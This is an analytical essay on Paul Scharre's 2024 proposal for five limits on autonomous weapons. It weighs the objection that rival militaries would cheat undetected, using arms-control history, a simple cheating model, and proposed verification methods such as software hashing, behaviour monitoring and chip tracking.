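# Paul Scharre's proposed limits on military AI, and the objection that rivals would cheat undetected

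## The five limits Scharre proposes

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person activates it, searches for, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Governments have argued since 2014 over whether to ban such weapons, restrict them or leave them to the existing laws of war. Most of this debate takes place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons such as land mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. In February 2024 the American defence analyst Paul Scharre proposed giving up on a total ban and pursuing five narrower limits. Sceptics of such limits answer that rival militaries would break them and that nobody could find out.

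Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Scharre, 2024), which sets out his proposal, appeared in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. It opens with the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone whose maker claimed that it had already chosen and attacked targets by itself on a small scale. Nobody had independently confirmed this, but Scharre had no doubt that the technology for such a weapon existed.

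### Degrees of autonomy

When Scharre wrote, the drones that Russia and Ukraine were using were not autonomous weapons, however much software they carried, because pilots on the ground still steered them and chose what to hit.

Air defences are a harder case. At least 30 countries operate air and missile defence systems, or anti-rocket systems for vehicles, that have an automatic mode. Once the crew switches this mode on, the system detects incoming rockets, missiles or aircraft and fires at them. Scharre calls these weapons partially autonomous because people supervise them and can step in if something goes wrong. Read strictly, though, the usual definition covers them too, since nobody approves each shot. The American Patriot missile system, for example, is designed to fire faster than any human could react. It differs from the weapons Scharre worries about because a crew watches it and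 it may shoot at only a few kinds of target, all of them in the air.

So the distinction is one of degree. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, make this argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, from October 2026. They measure autonomy by how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which they say depends on both the weapon's technology and how people choose to use it. They don't count decision-support systems as autonomous weapons. These programs, such as the Maven Smart System that US Central Command has used, recommend targets to a commander. A person then decides whether to attack and hands the target to an operator, whose weapon may or may not be autonomous.

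Diplomats in Geneva have also struggled to agree on how to define an autonomous weapon. The draft *Rolling text* (2025) of the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, defines it as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three verbs because they feared a looser definition would cover guided missiles. Most other states thought that including "identify" would exclude too many weapons. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) attribute the disagreement to each state's interest in which weapons a future agreement would leave out.

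### From jamming to war at machine speed

Scharre argues from the fact that a remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link to its pilot. Both sides in Ukraine jam these links, or locate the pilots and attack them. A drone that needs no pilot survives both tactics, so the enemy has to find and destroy the drone itself. An army that faces heavy jamming therefore has a strong reason to let its drones complete attacks on their own. Scharre thinks this is a small technical step from existing drones.

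Competition over speed then pushes automation further. Scharre expects that when one army uses AI to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, opponents will automate to keep pace, the first army will automate more in response, and each round will leave less for people to decide. In principle, the first army could instead use the time it saves to deliberate. He compares this competition to high-frequency trading, where algorithms buy and sell shares faster than any trader can follow. He also cites Chen Hanghui, a Chinese military scholar, who has written of a battlefield "singularity" at which fighting moves faster than people can make decisions. Past that point, machines would plan whole campaigns as well as pick targets, and people might find it hard even to end a war.

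Scharre's point about jamming rests on what armies were already doing in Ukraine. The spiral of speed is a forecast, which he supports with a plausible mechanism and an analogy from finance. Events have moved more slowly than his tone suggested. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that activists knew of autonomous strikes by armed drones in a few conflict zones but that there had been no widespread rollout.

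### Why not ban them all?

Around 30 countries and a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations were calling for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons before armies deployed them. Scharre grants that governments have had some success in banning chemical and biological weapons and cluster munitions, but he thinks autonomous weapons are different because they are not yet fully developed. Nobody can say how harmful or useful they will be, and governments seldom give up a promising weapon over uncertain warnings.

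Any CCW member can block a decision, and Russia and the United States have both opposed a ban, arguing that the existing law of war is enough. Campaigners can seek a ban outside the CCW, but Scharre considers a ban meaningless if it leaves out the major military powers.

Scharre is slightly inconsistent about the military value of autonomous weapons. He first writes that it is unknown, but by the end of the article he calls it "simply too great" for a ban to work. He probably means that governments expect the value to be great, which is enough to keep them from signing a ban and would also tempt them to cheat on a narrower agreement.

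### The five measures

**The human-judgement rule** would set the minimum part that a person must play in a decision to kill. Before anyone authorises an attack, a human decision-maker must have specific and sufficient information about:

- the intended target,
- the weapon,
- the environment,
- the context of the attack.

The information has to be good enough for that person to determine whether the attack is lawful. Scharre adds that countries could agree to limit the area, duration and set of targets for every use of an autonomous weapon, since human control would otherwise mean little. He says openly that an army that followed the rule could use autonomous weapons legitimately.

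**The antipersonnel ban** would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people but allow those that target only vehicles or equipment. The reason is that many fighters wear no uniform, and an algorithm would have difficulty telling a combatant with a rifle from a farmer guarding his land, or a real surrender from a feigned one. A tank is easier to recognise and cannot surrender. Scharre also claims that the harm from antipersonnel weapons would far exceed their military value. This is the weakest part of the case, because by his own account both armies in Ukraine already send small piloted drones after individual soldiers, and jamming gives them the same reason to automate those drones as any others.

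**The testing measure** is the mildest of the five. Countries would publish best practices for testing military AI, so that fewer systems fail by accident. Scharre wants the US government to go first. His precedent is that the US already tells other countries how it reviews the legality of new weapons, without releasing the content of individual reviews.

**The nuclear pledge** would commit nuclear powers to strict human control over nuclear weapons. Scharre wants the United States and the United Kingdom, which both declared such a policy in 2022, to persuade the others to do the same.

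**The incidents agreement** would give autonomous drones common rules for encounters in the air or at sea. In 2019 Iranian air defences shot down an American Global Hawk drone over the Strait of Hormuz, and in March 2023 a Russian fighter interfered with an American Reaper over the Black Sea and caused it to crash. People were flying both drones, so a person decided how the United States would respond. An autonomous drone would do what it was programmed to do, and if that included firing back, it could draw two states into a confrontation that nobody had chosen. Scharre's model is the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea.

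The measures differ a good deal in whom they would bind and how.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | Form and forum |
|---|---|---|
| Human-judgement rule | Any government that joins | A legal rule through the CCW or the UN General Assembly, or a political declaration |
| Antipersonnel ban | Any government that joins | A ban, with no particular forum |
| Testing measure | Nobody in law; the United States would lead by example | Voluntary sharing that builds on a US-led political declaration of 2023 |
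| Nuclear pledge | Nuclear powers, above all the five permanent members of the Security Council | Separate national statements or, better, a joint agreement; US–Chinese talks on AI as a further channel |
| Incidents agreement | States that send drones into contested air and waters | An agreement on the 1972 model, with no particular forum |

Scharre does not treat them as a package. Governments could take them up one at a time, in different forums and on different timetables.

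### Is human control real when the weapons number thousands?

A sceptic can agree with the human-judgement rule and still doubt that it would control anything in a large war. Suppose a commander releases 500 drones for an hour along twenty kilometres of front to destroy armoured vehicles. She can know how the drones performed in tests and what sort of ground they will cover, but not which vehicles they will find or who will be standing next to them. She is therefore approving a prediction of what the drones will do. If she receives several such requests a day while the enemy automates faster, she will probably approve them more quickly and ask fewer questions. Scharre himself gives the bleakest version of this objection when he describes a future in which people do little more than switch the machines on.

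Part of the answer is that controlling a weapon has never meant controlling each impact. An artillery officer who orders a barrage chooses the place, the duration and the kind of shell, and she is responsible for that choice even though she does not choose where every shell lands. Limits on area, time and targets require the same of a commander with drones. She can set them before the attack, and they work equally well for five drones or 500. If no commander could have sufficient information about 500 drones over twenty kilometres, the rule forbids that attack, and the commander must use fewer drones or a smaller area.

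This reply works only if the limits are tight, and Scharre gives no figures. A commander couldn't tell from his wording whether an hour is acceptable and a week is not. It is also unclear how anyone could have specific information about "the intended target" of a weapon that finds its own, unless the phrase means a class of objects such as tanks or radars. An army under pressure would interpret both points in its own favour. The sceptic is therefore right that a government could sign the rule, stretch the area and the hours, and keep very little control while claiming to comply, though this doesn't mean that human control must be an illusion at scale.

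Decision-support software raises the same worry. If a program proposes targets faster than an officer can examine them, the officer's approval may be only a formality, even though a human pilot flies the drone. Scharre's information requirement, as he words it, would cover that officer, but his limits on area and time would not, because he applies them only to autonomous weapons.

### Where the talks stand at the end of 2026

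The CCW's expert group adopted the report of its 2024–2026 sessions on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The group had finally agreed on how to characterise autonomous weapons, though Horowitz and Kahn note that this is not yet a definition. The human-judgement rule resembles a phrase used in these talks, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Bruun and colleagues report that most states had endorsed the phrase by the end of 2025, while India and Israel had reservations. Despite the broad agreement on wording, states disagree about whether it is legally binding. Austria and Pakistan hold that the law of war already implies such control, while the United States calls it useful guidance and denies that it is an existing legal requirement.

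The antipersonnel ban has less support in writing. The expert group's draft contained several prohibitions but not this one, and in August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) was still asking for any future treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that armies design or use to target humans directly.

It is still unclear whether there will be a treaty. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch treated the September report as a sufficient basis for negotiating one and called on states to begin at the CCW's Review Conference in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the same. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker result. States agreed to spend two more years working out a possible accord, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. According to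 Reuters in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

States can get around the consensus rule by going through the General Assembly. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A majority that large could open treaty negotiations over American and Russian objections, but it could not make either country join. Scharre's complaint about a ban without the major powers applies almost as strongly to a human-judgement rule without them.

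Scharre saw the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles that the US government launched in 2023, as the way to pursue the testing measure. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, and at a first plenary meeting that month they planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. That October the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported, and warned of "centralized control" of the technology.

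The REAIM summits, which the Netherlands began in 2023, might take over some of the work. Only 35 countries endorsed the outcome of the February 2026 summit in Spain, down from about 60 at each of the previous two, and neither the United States nor China was among them. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn still urge middle powers to continue and to take on the declaration's training and advice for other militaries. They argue that armed forces want to learn how to use AI safely, so exchanging testing methods helps the countries that take part even if no great power leads.

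In a memorandum, the Trump administration ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Scharre's team wrote the first version of that directive.

The incidents agreement fits none of these forums well. The CCW group works mainly on the law of armed conflict, but the states involved in the encounters over Hormuz and the Black Sea were not at war with each other. Navies or defence ministries could negotiate such an agreement directly, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1972.

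In the article, Scharre does not discuss how one government would check whether another was following any of the five measures. Others have raised two questions he leaves out: whether rival militaries would break or abandon the limits (defection), and whether anyone could find out if they did (verification).

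## Would rival militaries break the limits?

The most forceful official statement of the objection that rivals would cheat came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up to advise on the technology. In 2021 the commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it thought commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, argued that a ban would mainly put pressure on countries that obey international law, including the United States and its allies, and little on the states most likely to use such weapons recklessly. The chapter also argued that if some allies joined while the United States stayed out, US and allied forces would find it harder to fight together.

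The Commission's evidence was mostly about how Russia and China develop weapons. Neither had published anything like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Russia had sent poorly performing robotic vehicles into combat in Syria, and a Chinese manufacturer was advertising its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. This is a reason to expect carelessness, but it doesn't show that either country breaks arms agreements. There is better evidence for that. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons while it was building a huge secret programme, which ran into the 1990s. Russia later tested missiles that a 1987 treaty with the United States prohibited, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, describe both cases, although they are defending arms control. (Megan Lamberth was Scharre's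 colleague at the Center for a New American Security.)

Scharre also rejects a total ban, and the Commission left room for limits on particular types of weapon if states could verify them. But the worry about cheating also applies to his narrower limits, since a government that would sign a ban it didn't intend to keep could just as easily do the same with a rule requiring human judgement. Critics quoted in the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* replied that the Commission's advice risked driving an arms race. They have a point, because if every government assumes that its rivals will cheat, they will all arm, including those that would have kept their word.

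### How much would a cheat gain?

The temptation to cheat depends on how useful the weapons are, and the war in Ukraine is the best available test. Scharre, who visited the country in 2024, said in an interview for Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024) that Ukrainian companies were responding to jamming by adding autonomy, faster than diplomacy could keep up. Yet activists cited by the Associated Press in November 2026 knew of no widespread rollout. They may have missed some strikes, because a drone that has chosen its own target can look just like a piloted one.

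After more than four years of heavy jamming, autonomous targeting does not seem to have become the normal way to fight. Either the technology is not yet good enough or armies have found other ways to cope. This helps Scharre's case, because armies give up a weapon more easily before they rely on it. But it also means that nobody knows how useful the weapon is, and a losing army has a strong reason to try it.

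### A model of cheating

A simple game shows how the gain from cheating interacts with the time it takes to discover the cheating. Its numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real weapon.

Two states decide in each round whether to keep a limit. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. In a single round, cheating earns more points whatever the other state does, so both cheat and get 1 point instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

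Repetition can rescue restraint, because a cheat now puts future rounds at risk. Let *d* be the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with the present one, somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that the victim discovers the cheating after *k* rounds and that restraint then ends for good. A state that keeps the limit gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A cheat gets 5 for *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth (5 − 4*d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*). Keeping the limit is at least as good when

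*d*^*k* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At *d* = 0.9, restraint holds with a delay of six rounds (0.9^6 is about 0.53) but not seven (about 0.48). The result is very different under other assumptions.

| Situation | Payoff from cheating | *d* | *d*^*k* must be at least | Longest delay that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6 rounds |
| More valuable weapon | 9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 2 rounds |
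| Desperate war | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 round |
| More valuable weapon in a desperate war | 9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | None |
| Mutual arming is a disaster (−5 instead of 1) | 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 15 rounds |

(In the last row, being cheated has to be worse than −5, or the victim would rather put up with it.)

The Commission's pessimism is warranted in the desperate wars. A government that may not survive the year cares little about future rounds, and if the weapon is valuable enough, even the prospect of being caught within one round will not deter it. In the last row, both sides dread a world in which everyone has the weapon, and restraint can survive when cheating takes a long time to discover. If cheating gained a side less than 3, the limit would need no policing.

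In the game, every breach is deliberate and the victim can retaliate in kind. In several of the historical cases, one of these was not true.

### What makes a limit last

Scharre and Lamberth explain arms control's past successes and failures by the desirability and feasibility of each limit. A limit is desirable when a weapon's perceived horror outweighs its military value. That horror may come from the wounds the weapon causes, its danger to civilians or its tendency to destabilise a crisis. A limit is feasible when the line is simple, armies can stay behind it, states can tell whether others are doing so, and only a few states have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth give military value the most weight of all these factors.

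Scharre argues that armies keep to a limit during a war mainly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind, and that the limit's legal form matters little. States have broken binding treaties, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without signing anything. If this is right, whether an accord is legally binding, a question long debated in Geneva, affects compliance less than either side supposes, though a written text does help to define the limit.

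The point about reprisals has some independent support. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by Lamberth and Scharre, cites the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. He also found that domestic institutions can make a democracy comply with a treaty for longer after its enemy has broken it. This partly supports the Commission's fear that law-abiding countries would carry most of the burden, although Morrow concluded that unilateral restraint was rare.

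### Gas, bombs and submarines

Poison gas is the clearest comparison, because limits on its use failed in the First World War and largely held in the Second. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, at Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it towards the French and British lines. Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain used gas within months, and soon both sides were firing it from artillery.

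In the Second World War all the major powers had stocks of gas but hardly used them on the battlefield. A broader treaty of 1925 helped, but Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference was that armies now knew gas caused terrible suffering, would not win the war, and would be used in return against whoever used it first. "No gas" was also a clear rule. The exceptions fit this explanation. Japan, for example, used gas against China, which had none to retaliate with.

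Autonomous weapons in 2026 look more like poison gas in 1914 than in 1939. No army knows yet whether such weapons would decide a war, and each suspects that its rivals are working on them.

The attempt to spare cities from bombing went differently. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany promptly bombed Warsaw, arguing that the existing rule protected only "undefended" cities. Poland could do little to retaliate, but Britain could bomb German cities, and for almost a year Hitler ordered his air force to attack only military targets in Britain. Then, on the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and neither side restrained its bombing again.

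Nobody deliberately broke the agreement in August 1940, and the British knew about the bombs at once. The agreement ended because a navigation error set off the reprisals whose threat had kept both sides in check. An antipersonnel ban could fail the same way. A drone allowed to attack trucks will sometimes hit a person by mistake, and the other side may well take it for a breach.

The rules on submarines failed because they were almost impossible to follow. Maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to see that the crew was safe. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for another crew. Britain made things worse by arming its merchant ships and ordering them to fire on or ram submarines. Germany tried to follow the rules at the start of both wars and gave up each time, in 1939 within weeks. The United States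 didn't try, and ordered its navy to wage unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A democracy under attack therefore dropped this limit faster than Nazi Germany had, although the Commission wrote as if defection were mainly something that Russia and China would do.

### Blinding lasers and land mines

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons prefer a more encouraging precedent, the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted it before any army had used these lasers in battle, and no state has used one since. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offered this ban as a model.

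The lawyer Rebecca Crootof argues that the ban on blinding lasers is a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combined her own research on weapons bans with a similar study by Sean Watts and listed twelve factors that help a ban to succeed. Only one of them, pressure from civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments knew they were giving up little with blinding lasers, because they could still use lasers for aiming or to dazzle an enemy temporarily. Autonomous weapons can work where people cannot survive or react in time, so giving them up would be a greater sacrifice. States had also not agreed on what counted as an autonomous weapon, and a breach would be hard to identify. Crootof thought these weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which nobody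 managed to ban, than with blinding lasers.

Crootof is convincing about a total ban, but the antipersonnel ban does somewhat better on the same list because it is narrower and leaves armies other ways to attack soldiers, including remotely piloted drones. Where jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot, though, armies may have no substitute for the banned weapons, and they would be most tempted to break the ban there.

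The closest precedent for Scharre's proposed antipersonnel ban is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Like the weapons he would ban, antipersonnel mines attack people without anyone choosing the victim. The treaty, like his proposal, does not ban weapons against vehicles. By 2022, 164 states had joined and members had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

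The treaty has since done badly under pressure. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have pulled out because of the security situation in their region, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not allow, and monitors found that it had used mines. Russia has used them widely throughout its invasion. The treaty still binds 162 countries. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020. That figure is weak evidence about the effect of the withdrawals, though, because about half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, and many came from old mines and other leftover explosives.

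The five countries that left did so openly, and none is known to have cheated first. They left because Russia, which had never accepted the limit, was using the weapon nearby. Scharre and Lamberth anticipated this in 2022, when they wrote that the war in Ukraine might lead other countries to doubt whether the goodwill was worth the military disadvantage. An antipersonnel ban without Russia would put the same countries in the same position.

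### Bans against rules

Scharre and Lamberth conclude from this history that complete bans have generally held better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The ban on gas held, but the rules to bomb only military targets and to sink merchant ships only after a warning did not. Scharre does not apply this finding to his 2024 proposals. It favours the antipersonnel ban but counts against the human-judgement rule, which he puts first.

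How much a commander must know under the human-judgement rule is a matter of degree, and Scharre himself warned in the 2024 interview that armies strip away restrictions on a weapon once a war becomes urgent. Some complicated rules have lasted, such as those in the American and Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles, but those treaties needed only two parties and governed what each side built in peacetime. The human-judgement rule would have to work for many armies during a war.

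*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, drew on the CCW's amended land-mine rules of 1996 to argue for regulation instead of a ban. Scharre and Lamberth, by contrast, call the CCW's mine rules a miserable failure and point to the 110 million mines that lay in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. But armies laid those mines before the 1996 amendments, so the figure can't be used to judge how well the amended rules worked.

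The antipersonnel ban also has exceptions. Its basic rule is "never against people", and the exceptions are in the definitions, much as they are in the land-mine treaty. Scharre and Lamberth admire this approach because a simple pledge carries more moral force than a list of exceptions. The exceptions would still matter in combat, because soldiers ride in trucks and on motorcycles, and an army that wanted to target them could program its drones to attack anything with wheels.

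The successful bans may have held more because the weapons had little value than because the bans were complete. Governments agree to give up a weapon entirely when they don't much need it, and insist on exceptions when they do. Russia proposed a ban on submarines in 1899 and Britain proposed one in 1921–22. Other governments refused, leaving only the rules that failed. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a total ban on submarines or military aircraft might have worked, but no major power was ready to try it. If the successful bans depended on the weapons' low value, the antipersonnel ban would hold only as long as automating small drones brought little advantage.

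The count of successes also depends on the judgment of Scharre and Lamberth, who decided which attempts had worked using a table from Scharre's doctoral thesis. For them, a limit that states sometimes break can still be a success, and they mark only six of the table's 44 attempts as outright failures. That standard is reasonable if the aim is to reduce harm, since a limit that most armies keep still saves lives, but it is less reassuring to a general who has to plan for the one enemy that breaks the limit. They rated the Mine Ban Treaty "generally successful, with some exceptions" in 2022, before the five countries on NATO's eastern edge withdrew.

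## Can compliance be checked?

A drone that a pilot steers by radio and a drone that picks its own targets may have the same airframe, motors, camera and warhead. The difference is in the software, which satellites can't photograph. Lamberth and Scharre count this among the main reasons military AI is hard to control. An inspector might notice a drone's sensors but couldn't tell what the drone does with the images.

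Inspecting a weapon's code would help only until its owner changed it. An army could show inspectors drones that fire only on a pilot's command, then load different software the same evening. Cheating on a missile treaty is slower, because the country has to build missiles, which takes factories and years. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which opposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2021, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" and asked the government to fix this.

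Perfect verification has never been the standard, though. Paul Nitze, who helped negotiate American arms treaties with the Soviet Union, wanted checks good enough to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) adopts this standard and adds that even weaker checks can discourage would-be cheats who aren't sure they can evade them.

### Inspectors as spies

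States seldom let their rivals inspect everything, though doing so could solve the problem of undetected cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the risk that an inspection thorough enough to expose cheating would also expose weaknesses that the inspecting side could use in a war.

Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. He therefore kept inspectors away from the places they most needed to see, and Washington took this as a sign of hidden weapons.

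Drones are even harder to inspect without exposing military secrets. An inspector who learned how a drone recognises a tank would also learn how to disguise a tank from it.

Coe and Vaynman's model of cheating suggests a further difficulty with software. Suppose that one round of secret arming succeeds with probability *p*, and that the rival notices an unsuccessful attempt with probability *q*. Let *S* be what the deal is worth to both sides together, compared with having no deal, and let *G* be what a successful cheat gains, compared with being caught and punished. If arming costs nothing, a deal can hold only when

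[*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G*.

The left side is the chance that the cheating is discovered, multiplied by the most that the cheat can then lose. If *S* = 10 and *G* = 20, for example, and the weapon takes a long time to build, with *p* = 0.1, the rival has to notice only about 11% of failed attempts. At *p* = 0.3 it has to notice 43%, and at *p* = 0.5 all of them. Above *p* = 0.5, no monitoring is good enough, because the cheat has usually finished before anyone can react.

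Battleships are at the slow end of this range and software updates at the fast end. Coe and Vaynman built their model for slow arming, and they assume that a state that has armed successfully will reveal it to bargain. A government that had switched its drones to autonomous targeting might prefer to keep quiet, which would make a deal harder to sustain. But if autonomy adds little to what a piloted drone can do, *G* is small and the deal can hold despite poor monitoring.

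Scharre and Lamberth suggest four ways to address the problem of checking compliance: inspecting the software, limiting features visible from outside, regulating behaviour, and controlling computing hardware.

### Inspecting the software

Outside observers would examine weapons and their code to confirm that the software does only what an agreement allows. As described above, inspections could expose a country's military secrets, and the country could update the software afterward.

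Mittelsteadt tries to deal with both. To protect secrets, he would have inspectors look at much less of the drone. The owner could keep its operating system and navigation closed and open only the part that releases the weapon. Inspectors would then trace where the command to fire can come from. If it can come from a closed part, they have to assume that an AI might give it. If it can come only from an open part that leads back to a human operator, the drone passes.

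Inspectors would keep a cryptographic hash of the code to detect later changes. The hash is a short string of characters computed from the code. It changes completely if anyone alters a single line, but it doesn't reveal what the code says. A device on the drone could periodically recompute the hash and broadcast it. Mittelsteadt also proposes a sensor that measures the faint radiation a processor gives off as it runs. In Pentagon-funded research, a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99% of the time.

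He presents these as ideas for engineers to test, and they are far from ready. Many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide into open and closed parts. A hash shows that the code has changed but not whether the change matters, and an army at war has to keep updating its drones to beat new jamming. Lamberth and Scharre worry that a harmless update just before a conflict could look like a breach. A combat drone that broadcasts regularly would also be easier to find and shoot down.

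A more basic problem is that Mittelsteadt's method would show whether an AI can fire the weapon, which Scharre's proposals sometimes allow. The human-judgement rule allows it as long as the commander knew enough beforehand, and nothing inside the drone records what she knew. The antipersonnel ban allows autonomous attacks on vehicles, so inspectors would have to find out what the drone would shoot at. A drone designed to spare people may need software that recognises them, and the same software would also work in a drone designed to kill them.

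Research since 2021 has not solved the verification problem. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that there is still no way to verify whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, but attempts to read the inner workings of neural networks have not produced evidence that experts would accept in the same way. Fujimoto and Benz are mainly concerned with large models that advise commanders. The software in a small drone is simpler and may be easier to test, but inspectors would still learn only about the version they were given.

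### Banning the whole machine

If nobody can tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one, governments could ban both. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of banning all small armed drones, whatever their software. Inspectors would check size, weight and payload, which are hard to change quickly. Any banned drone on a battlefield would be proof of a breach.

The model for this is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Both governments were worried about the nuclear warheads, but the treaty covered both kinds because a missile is easier to identify than the warhead it carries.

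This approach would be hard to apply to small drones. Both armies in Ukraine depend on piloted ones and are unlikely to give them up to make a ban on autonomous ones easier to check. Civilian drones are a problem too, because a soldier can strap a grenade to one. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and businesses use them. They found that drones since 2006, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology and satellites were both hard to distinguish and widely used. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and expect AI to fall into it. The approach has better prospects with large weapons, such as uncrewed warships, which are easier to count and have fewer civilian lookalikes.

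### Watching what drones do

A rule can govern how a system behaves without restricting its software. Governments might agree, for example, on how an autonomous ship must act near other ships. Each navy could program its vessels as it liked, and the other side would judge compliance by watching how those vessels act.

Watching how a weapon behaves can reveal a breach when the behaviour itself is banned, but not when the breach lies in how someone made a decision. Soldiers under attack can see a drone dive at them, but not whether a pilot chose them as the target. If it keeps coming through heavy jamming, they may suspect it is autonomous. But the pilot could be controlling it through a fibre-optic cable, or could have picked the target before the link failed and left the software to finish the attack. Neither case involves an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. Evidence from captured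 drones and a long pattern of strikes could settle the matter, but gathering it would take time.

Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, but admit that other states would learn of a breach only after it had done harm. A software update can also change how a whole fleet behaves, so its past compliance is weak evidence that it will keep complying.

### Counting the chips

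The last approach is to control computers. Companies train the most capable AI models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and only a few factories make these chips. Inspectors could track the chips, watch the data centres and demand records of how their owners used them. Lamberth and Scharre like this option because a cheat who smuggles in a few hundred chips still can't train a leading model.

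Much recent work on verification takes this approach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size. Data centres are visible and use a lot of power, and chips might one day certify how they were used without revealing the details. But Daley warns that even innocuous records could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers. A state that fears this will restrict access, its rival will become doubtful and demand more, and those demands will increase the fear. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, but this is far from a working system that could withstand a hostile government.

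None of this helps much with drones. Using a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, and a program that recognises trucks is tiny compared with the models Daley has in mind. An army could train one using less computing power than any plausible threshold. It could also adapt a model somebody else had published, since nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating. Inspecting the drones' own chips would help only slightly more. Mittelsteadt expected most AI systems to use specialised chips within five years, which would make those systems easier to spot, but he conceded that small drones might be able to run on ordinary processors.

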